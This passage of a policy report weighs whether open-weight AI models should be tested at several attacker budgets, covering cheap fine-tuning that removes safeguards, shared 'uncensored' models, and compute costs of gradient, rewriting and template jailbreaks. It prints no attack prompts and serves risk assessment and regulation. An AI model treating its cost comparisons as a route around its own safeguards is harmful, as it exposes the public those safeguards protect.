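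The tiny budget, by contrast, makes the result more worrying. Wei and colleagues chose it to show how little an attacker needs, and they list what a real attacker could add, such as web browsing, a person to study the failures, and more advanced training methods.

The closest work to a replication on 2026 models is by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI. It covers only half of the original idea, because they gave the models more tokens and more chances to submit an answer but didn't change the weights. They tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

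Larger token budgets let models complete much longer cyber tasks. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best recent models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps the same budget will miss more capability each year.

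Extra computing doesn't always help much. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works. If so, the results provide little evidence about biological weapons, where checking a step may take weeks in a laboratory.

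In cybersecurity, a bigger budget may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the two using one benchmark for each. Attack success rose steadily with spending, but on the defensive task, searching security logs, the strongest models came close to their best score after about 20 tool calls. Two benchmarks are only weak evidence of a general difference.

In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, success on two simulated networks rose by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, and the institute saw no plateau. This strengthens the case for testing at several budgets, but it also makes it hard to legally require developers to test until the score levels off, because that might never happen. A rule could instead set a maximum budget and require the developer to report how success changes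 with budget up to that maximum.

Testing a model across a range of budgets costs little more than testing it at the largest one. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens a model has used when it first solves a task, so one long run also shows what the model would have achieved on every smaller budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Tests that involve retraining cost extra, but the cost of these runs is trivial for a company that can afford to train a leading model.

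McFadyen and colleagues also argue that a regulator should want the whole curve, because the upper end shows what a well-funded attacker could do and the lower end shows how many other people could do the same.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models add another argument for these tests, because a testing mistake is harder to fix after the weights are released. A provider can correct or withdraw a model it serves, which limits the damage to what happens before it reacts. It can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so the mistake lasts as long as people find the model useful.

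Suppose that misuse of a model does $10 million of damage a month, that a provider would take two months to notice and stop it, and that a downloaded copy stays useful for two years. The same testing error then costs $20 million for the served model and $240 million for the open one, so it would be worth spending up to twelve times as much to avoid the error before an open release. These numbers are invented and ignore the possibility that the attackers would have used another model anyway, but the example illustrates why the same quality of testing might be adequate for a served model and not for an open one.

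Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can publish the weights of a closed model next year, but can't take back the ones it published last year. Waiting keeps both options open. The framework's authors have some credibility on this, because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, publishes leading open-weight models itself. (The other is Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety.)

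They add that small increases in risk can accumulate over a series of releases, even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last. A developer who compares each new model only with those already available could miss how much the risk has grown overall. They therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

Errors in static tests matter more because a release is irreversible, but the case for replacing those tests also requires evidence that the errors are common and large. For cyberattacks, the Princeton and AISI results provide a good deal of that evidence. The case must also account for the benefits lost by delaying a release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open weights help researchers, people who need to keep data on their own machines, and defenders who want to inspect and adapt a model.

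### Worst-case tests and lower thresholds

A developer that can't correct a release afterwards has to find out beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Casper and colleagues call testing under tampering "necessary to assess real-world risks" from open models. They note that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against safeguards that withstand thousands of training steps. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also argue that existing practices, which mostly come from testing closed models, miss risks specific to open ones.

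Tse and colleagues go further, arguing that worst-case capability tests, run under adversarial fine-tuning, "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release". They say the developer should judge the model by its "upper envelope", meaning what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. Unrestricted release would be appropriate only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable for both the model and versions others might make from it. If the risk were tolerable only with extra protection, the developer could release the model in stages or restrict access to approved users. If the model crossed one of the framework's red lines, the developer would suspend the release.

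Tse and colleagues argue that one group with the skill and money to reach the upper envelope is enough to put the public at risk, even if few others could do it. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no skill can then download. The difficulty of an attack therefore protects the public only until somebody has done it and shared the model.

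They would also set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer must take extra precautions or hold the model back. For example, a company might be willing to serve a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, because it can watch its customers and close accounts. It might publish the weights only if the model solves less than 40%. These percentages are illustrative, and the framework doesn't set any. The same capability is likely to do more harm in an open-weight model, because nobody monitors its use and more people can modify it.

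A regulator who adopted both proposals could count the same danger twice. A lower threshold for the model as released allows for what fine-tuning could add, but if the tester has already fine-tuned the model, the score includes that gain. Tse and colleagues have a good reason to keep the threshold somewhat lower even then, since the lack of monitoring is a separate problem. But the regulator would have to decide how much of the reduction was for modification and remove that part for developers who had measured it.

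The framework limits the burden of evaluation by matching it to the model's capabilities. Releases more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well behind the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation because their marginal risk is low.

A worst-case test gives only one high result, and it may not show whether an attacker would need $36 or $36 million to reach it. Wei and colleagues want results across the full range of attacker budgets.

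### Why voluntary testing might not be enough

Most of these papers recommend better practice, not a statute, so a legal duty needs further justification. Wei's argument about foreseeability provides some, but the stronger reason is that developers who test honestly are at a disadvantage. A company that retrains its model to look for the worst case will usually report a higher risk than a competitor that doesn't, even if the two models are equally dangerous. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers to rely on superficial safeguards, which look good in an ordinary evaluation but disappear after a little fine-tuning. If every developer had to test with the same budgets and kinds of modification, thorough testing would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

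Laws and company policies also increasingly depend on thresholds, which mean little if the developer can choose the token budget for the test. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A rule that took effect at 20% could cover that model if it were tested with the larger budget, but not with the smaller one. A company could avoid the rule without cheating, since the smaller budget is a normal one.

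The evidence best supports a fairly narrow requirement for cyberattacks: developers would report success rates at several budgets, up to a maximum the regulator sets, and would include fine-tuning if they planned to publish the weights. For other dangers, such as biological weapons, supporters have a plausible argument but much less data on how risk rises with an attacker's spending.

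## The case against such a requirement

The most careful critics of rules for open-weight models accept that other people can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. They object to what lawmakers might conclude from this, because an attacker may already have an equally good tool, or whoever retrained the model may be to blame. A rule aimed at downloadable models may also fail to address the same weakness in models offered as an online service.

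### What a release adds to existing tools

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the argument from marginal risk in detail, comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. A model that describes a pathogen accurately adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information. They cite two studies that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

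Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and assesses how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, judges how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The group checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. It considers those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, though it doesn't call them wrong.

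The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the fine-tuned model, and many of these models run on a laptop or a phone.

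The US government took a similar approach in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), part of the Commerce Department, studied open weights under an order from President Biden. According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology, and greater for future releases than for models people can already download. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had told the agency that "available evidence of the marginal risks of open release does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks, a data and AI company, also wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level".

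NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time", but recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. The Trump administration has been more supportive of open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 committed to encouraging them, and also directed a testing centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate leading models for national security risks.

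The argument from marginal risk is a good one against any rule that relies on a single worst-case score. If a retrained model completes 90% of a set of hacking tasks, a regulator can't tell whether its release matters without knowing what attackers could do before. But the same argument makes the case for testing at several budgets stronger. The addition at an attacker's budget B is

M(B) = R_new(B) − R_old(B)

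where R_new(B) is the highest success rate that budget can buy with the new model, and R_old(B) is the highest it can buy with anything already available. Suppose that an attacker with $1 million reaches 90% with either. For that attacker, the release adds nothing. An attacker with $36 might reach 75% with the new model and only 50% without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. (The percentages are invented.) A tester who compared only the worst cases would find no marginal risk, and would miss the attackers for whom the release made a difference, who are probably also the more numerous.

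Anyone who follows the six steps carefully therefore needs something like a risk-compute curve. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to specify the attacker's resources and consider how falling running costs would change the result. The analyst also needs a matching curve for existing models. A developer can draw one for open-weight rivals, and OpenAI made a more limited comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b. Drawing one for closed rivals is harder because their owners control what outsiders can test.

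The group's finding about cybersecurity is also dated. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but AISI has since found models that can complete tasks lasting many hours, so somebody needs to repeat the assessment. A related difficulty, which NTIA foresaw, is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

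### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk works less well as a rule for deciding which models developers may release. Each release adds to what is already available, so the next developer compares its model with a more dangerous baseline.

If a regulator permits any model that raises the overall risk by no more than 5%, 24 releases that each pass could raise the risk to 1.05^24 times its starting level, or about 3.2 times. A developer whose new model would raise the risk by 25% could also get it approved by releasing it in five steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk, then compare marginal risk with that level.

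Having several developers makes the problem worse. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month and together raise it by about 10%. The post also argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the total risk can't be very small, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable.

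Companies already reason this way about their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if the company confirmed the facts rigorously, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in London, note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They worry that the least careful company could end up setting the standard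 for everyone.

They also question the claim that a second dangerous model adds nothing to the first. For misuse, the claim holds only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. A closed model may be easier to use than an open one that needs its own hardware, and two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone.

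One solution is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models now available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they mean. A fixed baseline stops the slow climb in total risk, but used alone it would fail a small company whose model is no more dangerous than ten others on the internet, even though blocking the model's release would protect almost nobody. A regulator could reasonably want both comparisons, one to see how far total risk has risen and the other to see what a particular decision would change.

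NTIA had already rejected the crudest use of marginal risk, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one. It said it considered marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

### Who should answer for a modified model

Two prominent critics of California's SB 1047 objected to how it assigned responsibility for harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, and that no developer can predict every use of a model. She expected developers to become defensive and open-source work to suffer. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.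 He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He wrote that motor makers would shut down or make motors too small to be useful if the law made them liable for every harmful use.

Kapoor and colleagues argued that duties making developers responsible for downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, because developers lose control over model weights once they publish them. They were writing about other proposals, including an AI liability plan from two US senators, but their reasoning applies equally to SB 1047.

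That objection is strong against making the developer police its users, but much weaker against requiring it to test, because the developer runs the tests on its own machines before the release, when it still controls the only copies. Similarly, a motor maker can test what happens when a motor is overloaded, even though it can't track the motors it sells. SB 1047's critics were right that the bill went well beyond testing, since it also forbade unreasonably risky releases.

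A testing duty can be limited to foreseeable changes, such as fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, so a developer would not have to predict every use. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that open weights allow such fine-tuning.

Holding the modifier responsible for the harm is fair, but often of little practical use. Casper and colleagues point out that open models tend to pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay compensation. The original developer is the last party that a regulator can reliably find before copies spread too widely to be recalled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers currently bear only some of the potential costs of the risks from general-purpose AI, so they have less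 reason to look for those risks than the public would want.

The law could hold both the modifier liable for an attack and the developer to account for not running a cheap test. Williams and colleagues describe a similar approach in asbestos cases. If a miner worked at five mines and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease, each company could argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a company could not escape liability simply by showing that a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. It is an open question whether they would, and Williams and colleagues don't claim to have done a full legal analysis.

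### What critics fear losing

The deterrence argument depends on how much good open weights do and how much a testing duty would discourage their release. Some of the benefits are specific enough to check. Researchers who study what goes on inside a model need its weights. Others can repeat their work only if the model stays available, and companies regularly retire closed models. Some studies need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

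Open weights also let a hospital or bank adapt a model without sending confidential data to another company. Tse and colleagues add that open models can serve places without a reliable internet connection and languages that a large developer might neglect. The company behind a closed model alone decides what the model may say, whereas people who download an open one can make different choices. Open weights can also keep many businesses from depending on one model, where a single flaw could affect them all at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a large part of the world's computers because so many used similar processors.

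Without open models, poorer countries may have no model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries, and regions with AI chips in only 30. A government without such facilities can still download a small model and run it on ordinary servers.

These benefits have limits. Some research, such as tracing how bias gets into a model, requires the training data as well as the weights. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has documented most of the economic benefits on a large scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a dilemma in which releasing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power.

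Evidence on the cost of compliance is much thinner. Kapoor and colleagues warn of "high compliance burdens" for open developers but give no figures. The size thresholds in existing proposals would exempt most small developers. Meta's Llama 2 models, which many people have built on, took 3.3 million GPU-hours to train on an older Nvidia chip, or about $6 million at February 2024 prices. Even at the chip's theoretical top speed, the whole series used less than 4 × 10^24 operations. A developer training at that scale would have been below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

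The threshold matters because much of the cost of testing is the same for small developers as for large ones. AISI puts the cost of a long test run at about $10, but skilled testers, safe facilities and lawyers cost more. If a full programme cost $1 million (an invented figure), it would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but about 17% for a developer that spent $6 million. A rule with no threshold, or with one that failed to keep up with falling training costs, could therefore burden small developers disproportionately, as critics fear. But a high threshold could exempt small models, which can also become dangerous after cheap retraining.

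### A weakness that served models share

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks both sides in the debate over open weights are wrong about where the problem lies. He accepts that fine-tuning can remove safeguards very cheaply. His main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. But the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. They also broke the safeguards of Llama 2, an open model. Gomes concludes that a government which restricts downloads blocks one way to exploit the weakness without fixing it. He is only partly right to equate the two kinds of model, since a provider that sells fine-tuning can still refuse a job or delete the modified model afterwards.

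He also expects restrictions to push people towards unmonitored channels. He cites smugglers who got at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples make it plausible that people would also evade a ban on open weights, but they concern hardware and office software, so they don't show how much evasion to expect.

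Gomes's argument mostly supports a testing requirement. If customers can retrain a served model, its developer should have to test what they could turn it into, just as the developer of an open model should. That would widen the duty, since the previous section found good evidence for fine-tuning tests only where developers plan to publish the weights. His remedies for the removal of safeguards include safety evaluations before release, new tests after modification and mandatory red-teaming (adversarial testing), and he doesn't treat measurement as a restriction.

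His preferred solution is to build controls into AI chips so that they can produce a trustworthy record of what they have run. He would start by recording training runs above a set amount of computing, but this would miss the attack he describes. At the $4.50 an hour that Wei used, the attack's 20 cents pays for less than three minutes on one chip, and a threshold low enough to record such a run would also catch almost every student and hobbyist. Controls on chips might help with large training runs, but somebody would still have to find out in advance what cheap changes to an existing model can do.

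The displacement argument could count against measurement if testing were so expensive or slow that developers stopped publishing weights, or published them only from countries without the rule. The effect would then be much like that of a restriction. A regulator can reduce that danger with a capped budget, a fixed deadline and a threshold that exempts small models, but can't remove it, because a developer might also hold a model back for fear of what the tests would reveal.

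### Measuring the risk and acting on it

Several people who argued for assessing marginal risk have also argued for tampering tests. Four of Kapoor's co-authors, Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson, later joined Casper in the paper that called such tests necessary for assessing real-world risks. The Singapore document, though concerned about closed models, also concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires looking at malicious fine-tuning. NTIA opposed immediate restrictions but recommended "compelling audits, disclosures, and transparency" where appropriate, for both closed and open models, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

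The objections to measurement itself are therefore fairly modest. Tests cost money, the burden falls unevenly, and a badly chosen test can mislead. Critics may also distrust a promise that a law will only require measurement. Once a regulator knows that someone can make a model dangerous for $36, politicians will ask why it allowed the release. This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about politics and would apply to almost any safety test.

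Blocking a model's release needs much more justification than measuring its risk. The regulator has to know what the model adds to existing tools, how far the total risk has risen since a fixed date, and what the public would lose without the model. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't settle such decisions because it can't weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk. A risk-compute curve has the same limitation. SB 1047 combined the duty to test and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in one bill, so anyone who opposed the ban had to oppose the testing as well. A legislature could instead require developers to report the curve for each new model and for the best open-weight model available, and leave any power to block a release to a separate law.

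## Which attackers and changes to count, and in what units

Two companies could test the same model honestly and report very different risk-compute curves because one assumed the attacker was a student with a rented chip and the other assumed a professional team with its own data. A legislature that requires these curves would have to specify which attacker's spending they measure, what the attacker may do to the model, and what unit testers should use to measure the effort. These decisions fix the set of methods A and the budget B in the function R(A, B, t) from the opening section.

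### Describing the attacker

Developers' own safety policies contain little that a regulator could copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gave the most exact description, "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" when it discussed weapons of mass destruction. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published such policies, although they have the least control over their models after release.

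Several of the twelve promise realistic tests. Zhang objects that nobody can check this promise without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind. Five attempts at a task might be realistic for a hurried attacker with little money, and a hundred for a patient gang.

Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers, according to what they can do with an open-weight model:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
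- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit the model with public tools on a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

A tester can imitate the lower tiers fairly easily, by trying published jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the model on one server. A server usually holds eight chips, so renting one for a day costs about $860 at Wei's price of $4.50 per chip per hour. But the framework doesn't set a budget for any tier, and the upper two could cover anything from a small security firm to a government.

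Zhang offers a finer scheme with six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Equipment has four levels and the others have five. The levels for money are under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and above $10 million. The levels for time range from under a day to more than six months.

The money brackets are based mainly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A regulator could use such figures as some factual basis for test budgets, although they cover whole operations, most of which involved no AI. The top bracket rests on very few cases, and Zhang calls it preliminary.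 The thieves in the EU's Code of Practice, who have up to €1 million and several months, would fall near the border between the third and fourth brackets.

Two of Zhang's examples show why money alone is a poor description of an attacker. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000 to spend. The other is a five-person criminal group with at least $50,000 and good technical skills, but only a few days and little knowledge of its target. On a graph of risk against spending, the researcher would be near the left-hand edge, where a regulator might expect only amateurs. Because the researcher already knows the biology, Zhang would test whether the model helps with planning. For the criminals, the test would be whether it fills gaps in their knowledge.

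The scheme allows 12,500 combinations of levels, far too many to test. A regulator would have to choose perhaps three or four profiles for each kind of harm and publish them before the tests. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the results.

The two schemes also disagree about who can fine-tune a model. Tse and colleagues think a skilled developer, in the second of four tiers, can do it. Zhang reserves direct changes to the weights for experts, in the fourth of five levels, and suggests that testers match their methods to the attacker's level. A tester who followed this advice strictly would leave out fine-tuning when imitating the criminal group, which is at the third level and could easily pay for it. Tse and colleagues' placement looks more accurate for removing refusals, because the tools are public and the attack can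 cost tens of dollars. The disagreement also matters less than it seems, since the criminals may not have to do the work themselves.

### Modified models that anyone can download

Tse and colleagues say that the interaction between their tiers matters more than any single tier, because ordinary users can download models that a professional team has modified. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides some evidence of how often people publish such models. It describes a search of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that found 17,727 candidate repositories (project folders). GPT-5, a language model, classified 12,360 of these as related to removing safeguards. Of those, 3,471 held original "uncensored" models, and the rest held compressed versions, merged models or harmful training data.

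The compressed versions let people run a modified model on cheaper hardware, and others build software that removes most of the remaining work. The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Casper and colleagues note that websites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

These counts are imprecise because one set of weights can appear in many repositories, and GPT-5 will have misclassified some repositories. Many people also want an uncensored model for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, and removing a weak model's refusals doesn't make it capable.

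Publication changes the attacker's budget. If a modification costs P to make, n people use it and each spends D to run it, the average cost per person is

P / n + D

A $5,000 modification with 1,000 users costs $5 per user, and in practice most of them pay nothing. This is the Princeton study's distinction between adaptation-time and deployment-time compute, except that here the benefits carry over to other attackers as well as other targets.

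The evidence of sharing doesn't show that every attacker has the budget of the richest one. It mostly concerns the removal of refusals, which is cheap and which hobbyists give away. A gang that had spent $1 million on a better hacking model would have good reasons to keep it secret, and a government would have more. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise even to run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers, though somebody with the hardware could sell access to a modified copy.

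For an open-weight model, a sensible rule would treat the removal of refusals as free. The developer would start every test from a version that doesn't refuse, even when simulating an attacker with $100, and would count only further training, better scaffolds and longer runs against the attacker's budget. If a more expensive modification began to circulate, the regulator could add it to the starting point.

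### Outside data, search tools and stronger models

Attackers can also get help from outside the model by connecting it to a search engine, training it on data they have collected, or asking a stronger model to improve its scaffold. Wei and colleagues excluded such help so that they could attribute any improvement to the model, and they left a broader test to future work.

The group allowed some outside help but in effect excluded new knowledge about how to solve the challenges. The agent began with other researchers' scaffold, and the imagined attacker could practise on a copy of the target and learn whether each attempt had worked. The attacker could not use hints or corrected solutions, and the group dropped the stage of an earlier training method that gives the model hints on tasks it has failed.

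That was a good choice for an experiment meant to show what the model could do by itself. As a rule for developers, it would miss cases where the model and the outside source are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Tse and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer has filtered dangerous material out of its training data. The model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool, so a test without outside documents would make it look safer than it is.

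A regulator can address the attribution problem by giving an older model the same help. Suppose an old and a new model each solve 30% of a set of tasks alone, but with a search tool the old one solves 40% and the new one 80%. A test without outside help would show no difference, yet the new model adds 40 percentage points for anyone with an internet connection. If both models reached 80% with the tool, most of the danger would come from the tool, and releasing the new model would add nothing on these tasks.

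The same comparison also covers help from stronger models. If attackers can already get a stronger model to do the whole job, the baseline should include that model, and the new release may add little. But a served model that refuses to plan an attack may still write practice exercises or repair a scaffold, because these requests look innocent. The tester should therefore be able to use any model available to the public on the date of the test.

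Private data is harder to handle because a developer can't easily imitate an attacker who has years of unpublished laboratory records, and collecting similar records for the test could itself be dangerous. A regulator could require two curves, one without outside help and one with public tools and data, and ask the developer to describe separately what private data might add. The second curve roughly doubles the number of runs. Casper and colleagues warn that tests with fine-tuning already take a lot of computing power when many models need testing, so the regulator might ask for the second curve only at two or three budgets.

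### What a compute measure can show

The risk-compute curve of Ehghaghi and colleagues, introduced in the opening section, is the most developed attempt so far to put very different attacks on one scale. They tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten queries per request and ten repetitions of the experiment. They used three classes of attack. The first uses the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt affect the answer. The second uses another model to rewrite the request after each failure. The third applies ready-made templates.

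Each point on a curve corresponds to a number of permitted queries. Its height is the share of requests that succeed within that number, and its horizontal position is the average computing power used per request, with no more used once a request succeeds. The group summarises the curve in two numbers.

*Compute to 50% risk* is the average computing power at the first point where at least half of the requests succeed. If the success rate doesn't reach 50% within ten queries, the value is infinite. *Average efficiency* is meant to show how much success an attacker gains per unit of computing power. It helps when compute to 50% risk is infinite, because two attacks that both stay below 50% can still differ a lot in how much success they achieve with the same computing power.

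A legislature could not copy the second definition as written. The group defines average efficiency as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute, which gives the curve's average height, a success rate. But the published values are in risk per TFLOP (10^12 FLOP), so the calculation seems to include another division. Compute to 50% risk does not have this problem.

| Attack class | Tulu3-8B after its last training stage: compute to 50% risk | Qwen3-4B: compute to 50% risk before and after safety training | Qwen3-4B: success within ten queries before and after |
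|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 503.6 TFLOP | Not reached, then 189.0 TFLOP | 36%, then 67% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 72.4 TFLOP | 31.3, then 44.8 TFLOP | 98%, then 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 25.7 TFLOP | 21.2, then 24.5 TFLOP | 86%, then 83% |

On Tulu3-8B, a research model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, gradient-based attacks needed the most compute, about twenty times as much as template attacks, which needed the least, to reach the same success rate. Reporting only the gradient-based result would make the model look well protected, but an attacker would choose the templates. The risk envelope uses the best method available at each compute budget, so the relevant figure is 25.7. A rule should therefore require developers to report the lowest compute needed across all the classes of attack tested.

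Safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. It lowered the success rate of two classes of attack but nearly doubled that of the third, gradient-based search. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient-based search finds strings of text unlike any in the training. Against the rewriting attack, the original model resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained model at higher ones, so a regulator who tested at a single budget could find either model more resistant.

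Averages across kinds of harm can mislead too. In the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, the compute that template attacks needed to reach 50% risk differed about fivefold between categories, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst. For cybercrime, the attack gained more per unit of compute after safety training than before. A law concerned with catastrophic harm would need a separate curve for each danger.

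The measure also includes compute that no attacker has to use. The group counts the compute used by a "judge", a model with 8 billion parameters that reads every answer and decides whether the attack has worked. For the smallest target, with 0.5 billion parameters, the template attack took 8.2 TFLOP to reach 50%. Even ten answers of 320 tokens from that model use only 3.2 TFLOP by the formula in the opening section, so the judge must account for more than half of the total. An attacker could read the answers himself, so a rule should leave out the compute used for scoring unless the attack depends on it.

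Model size also distorts comparisons. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about fourteen times as many FLOP per token as one with 0.5 billion, so attacking it takes more compute even if its safeguards are no better. In the Qwen2.5 series, the compute needed for the gradient-based attack rose twentyfold between these two sizes, and most of the rise must come from running a bigger model. Someone who runs the weights himself has to supply that extra compute, but it is a poor measure of how well the safeguards work. A customer of a served model would instead pay the provider's price per token.

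### Converting FLOP into dollars and legal thresholds

To compare these results with the thresholds in the law, one has to convert between units. The round figure of 400 trillion FLOP a second, which the report has used so far, is about 40% of the peak speed of an H100. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

one H100-hour ≈ 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

At $4.50 an hour, $1 million pays for about 222,000 hours, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

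| Amount of computing | H100 time | Cost at $4.50 an hour | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% risk for Tulu3-8B with the most expensive attack class, per request | 1.3 seconds | 0.2 cents | 5 × 10^14 |
| The Princeton experiment | 8 hours | $36 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| An attacker with $1 million | 222,000 hours | $1 million | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| EU fallback threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk | 2.3 million hours | $10 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
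| SB 1047 threshold at which fine-tuning created a new covered model | 21 million hours | $94 million | 3 × 10^25 |

An attacker who spent $1 million entirely on fine-tuning would reach about a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. These thresholds would be far too high as budgets for a safety test, because a developer would have to spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate a kind of attacker that hardly exists outside governments and the largest companies.

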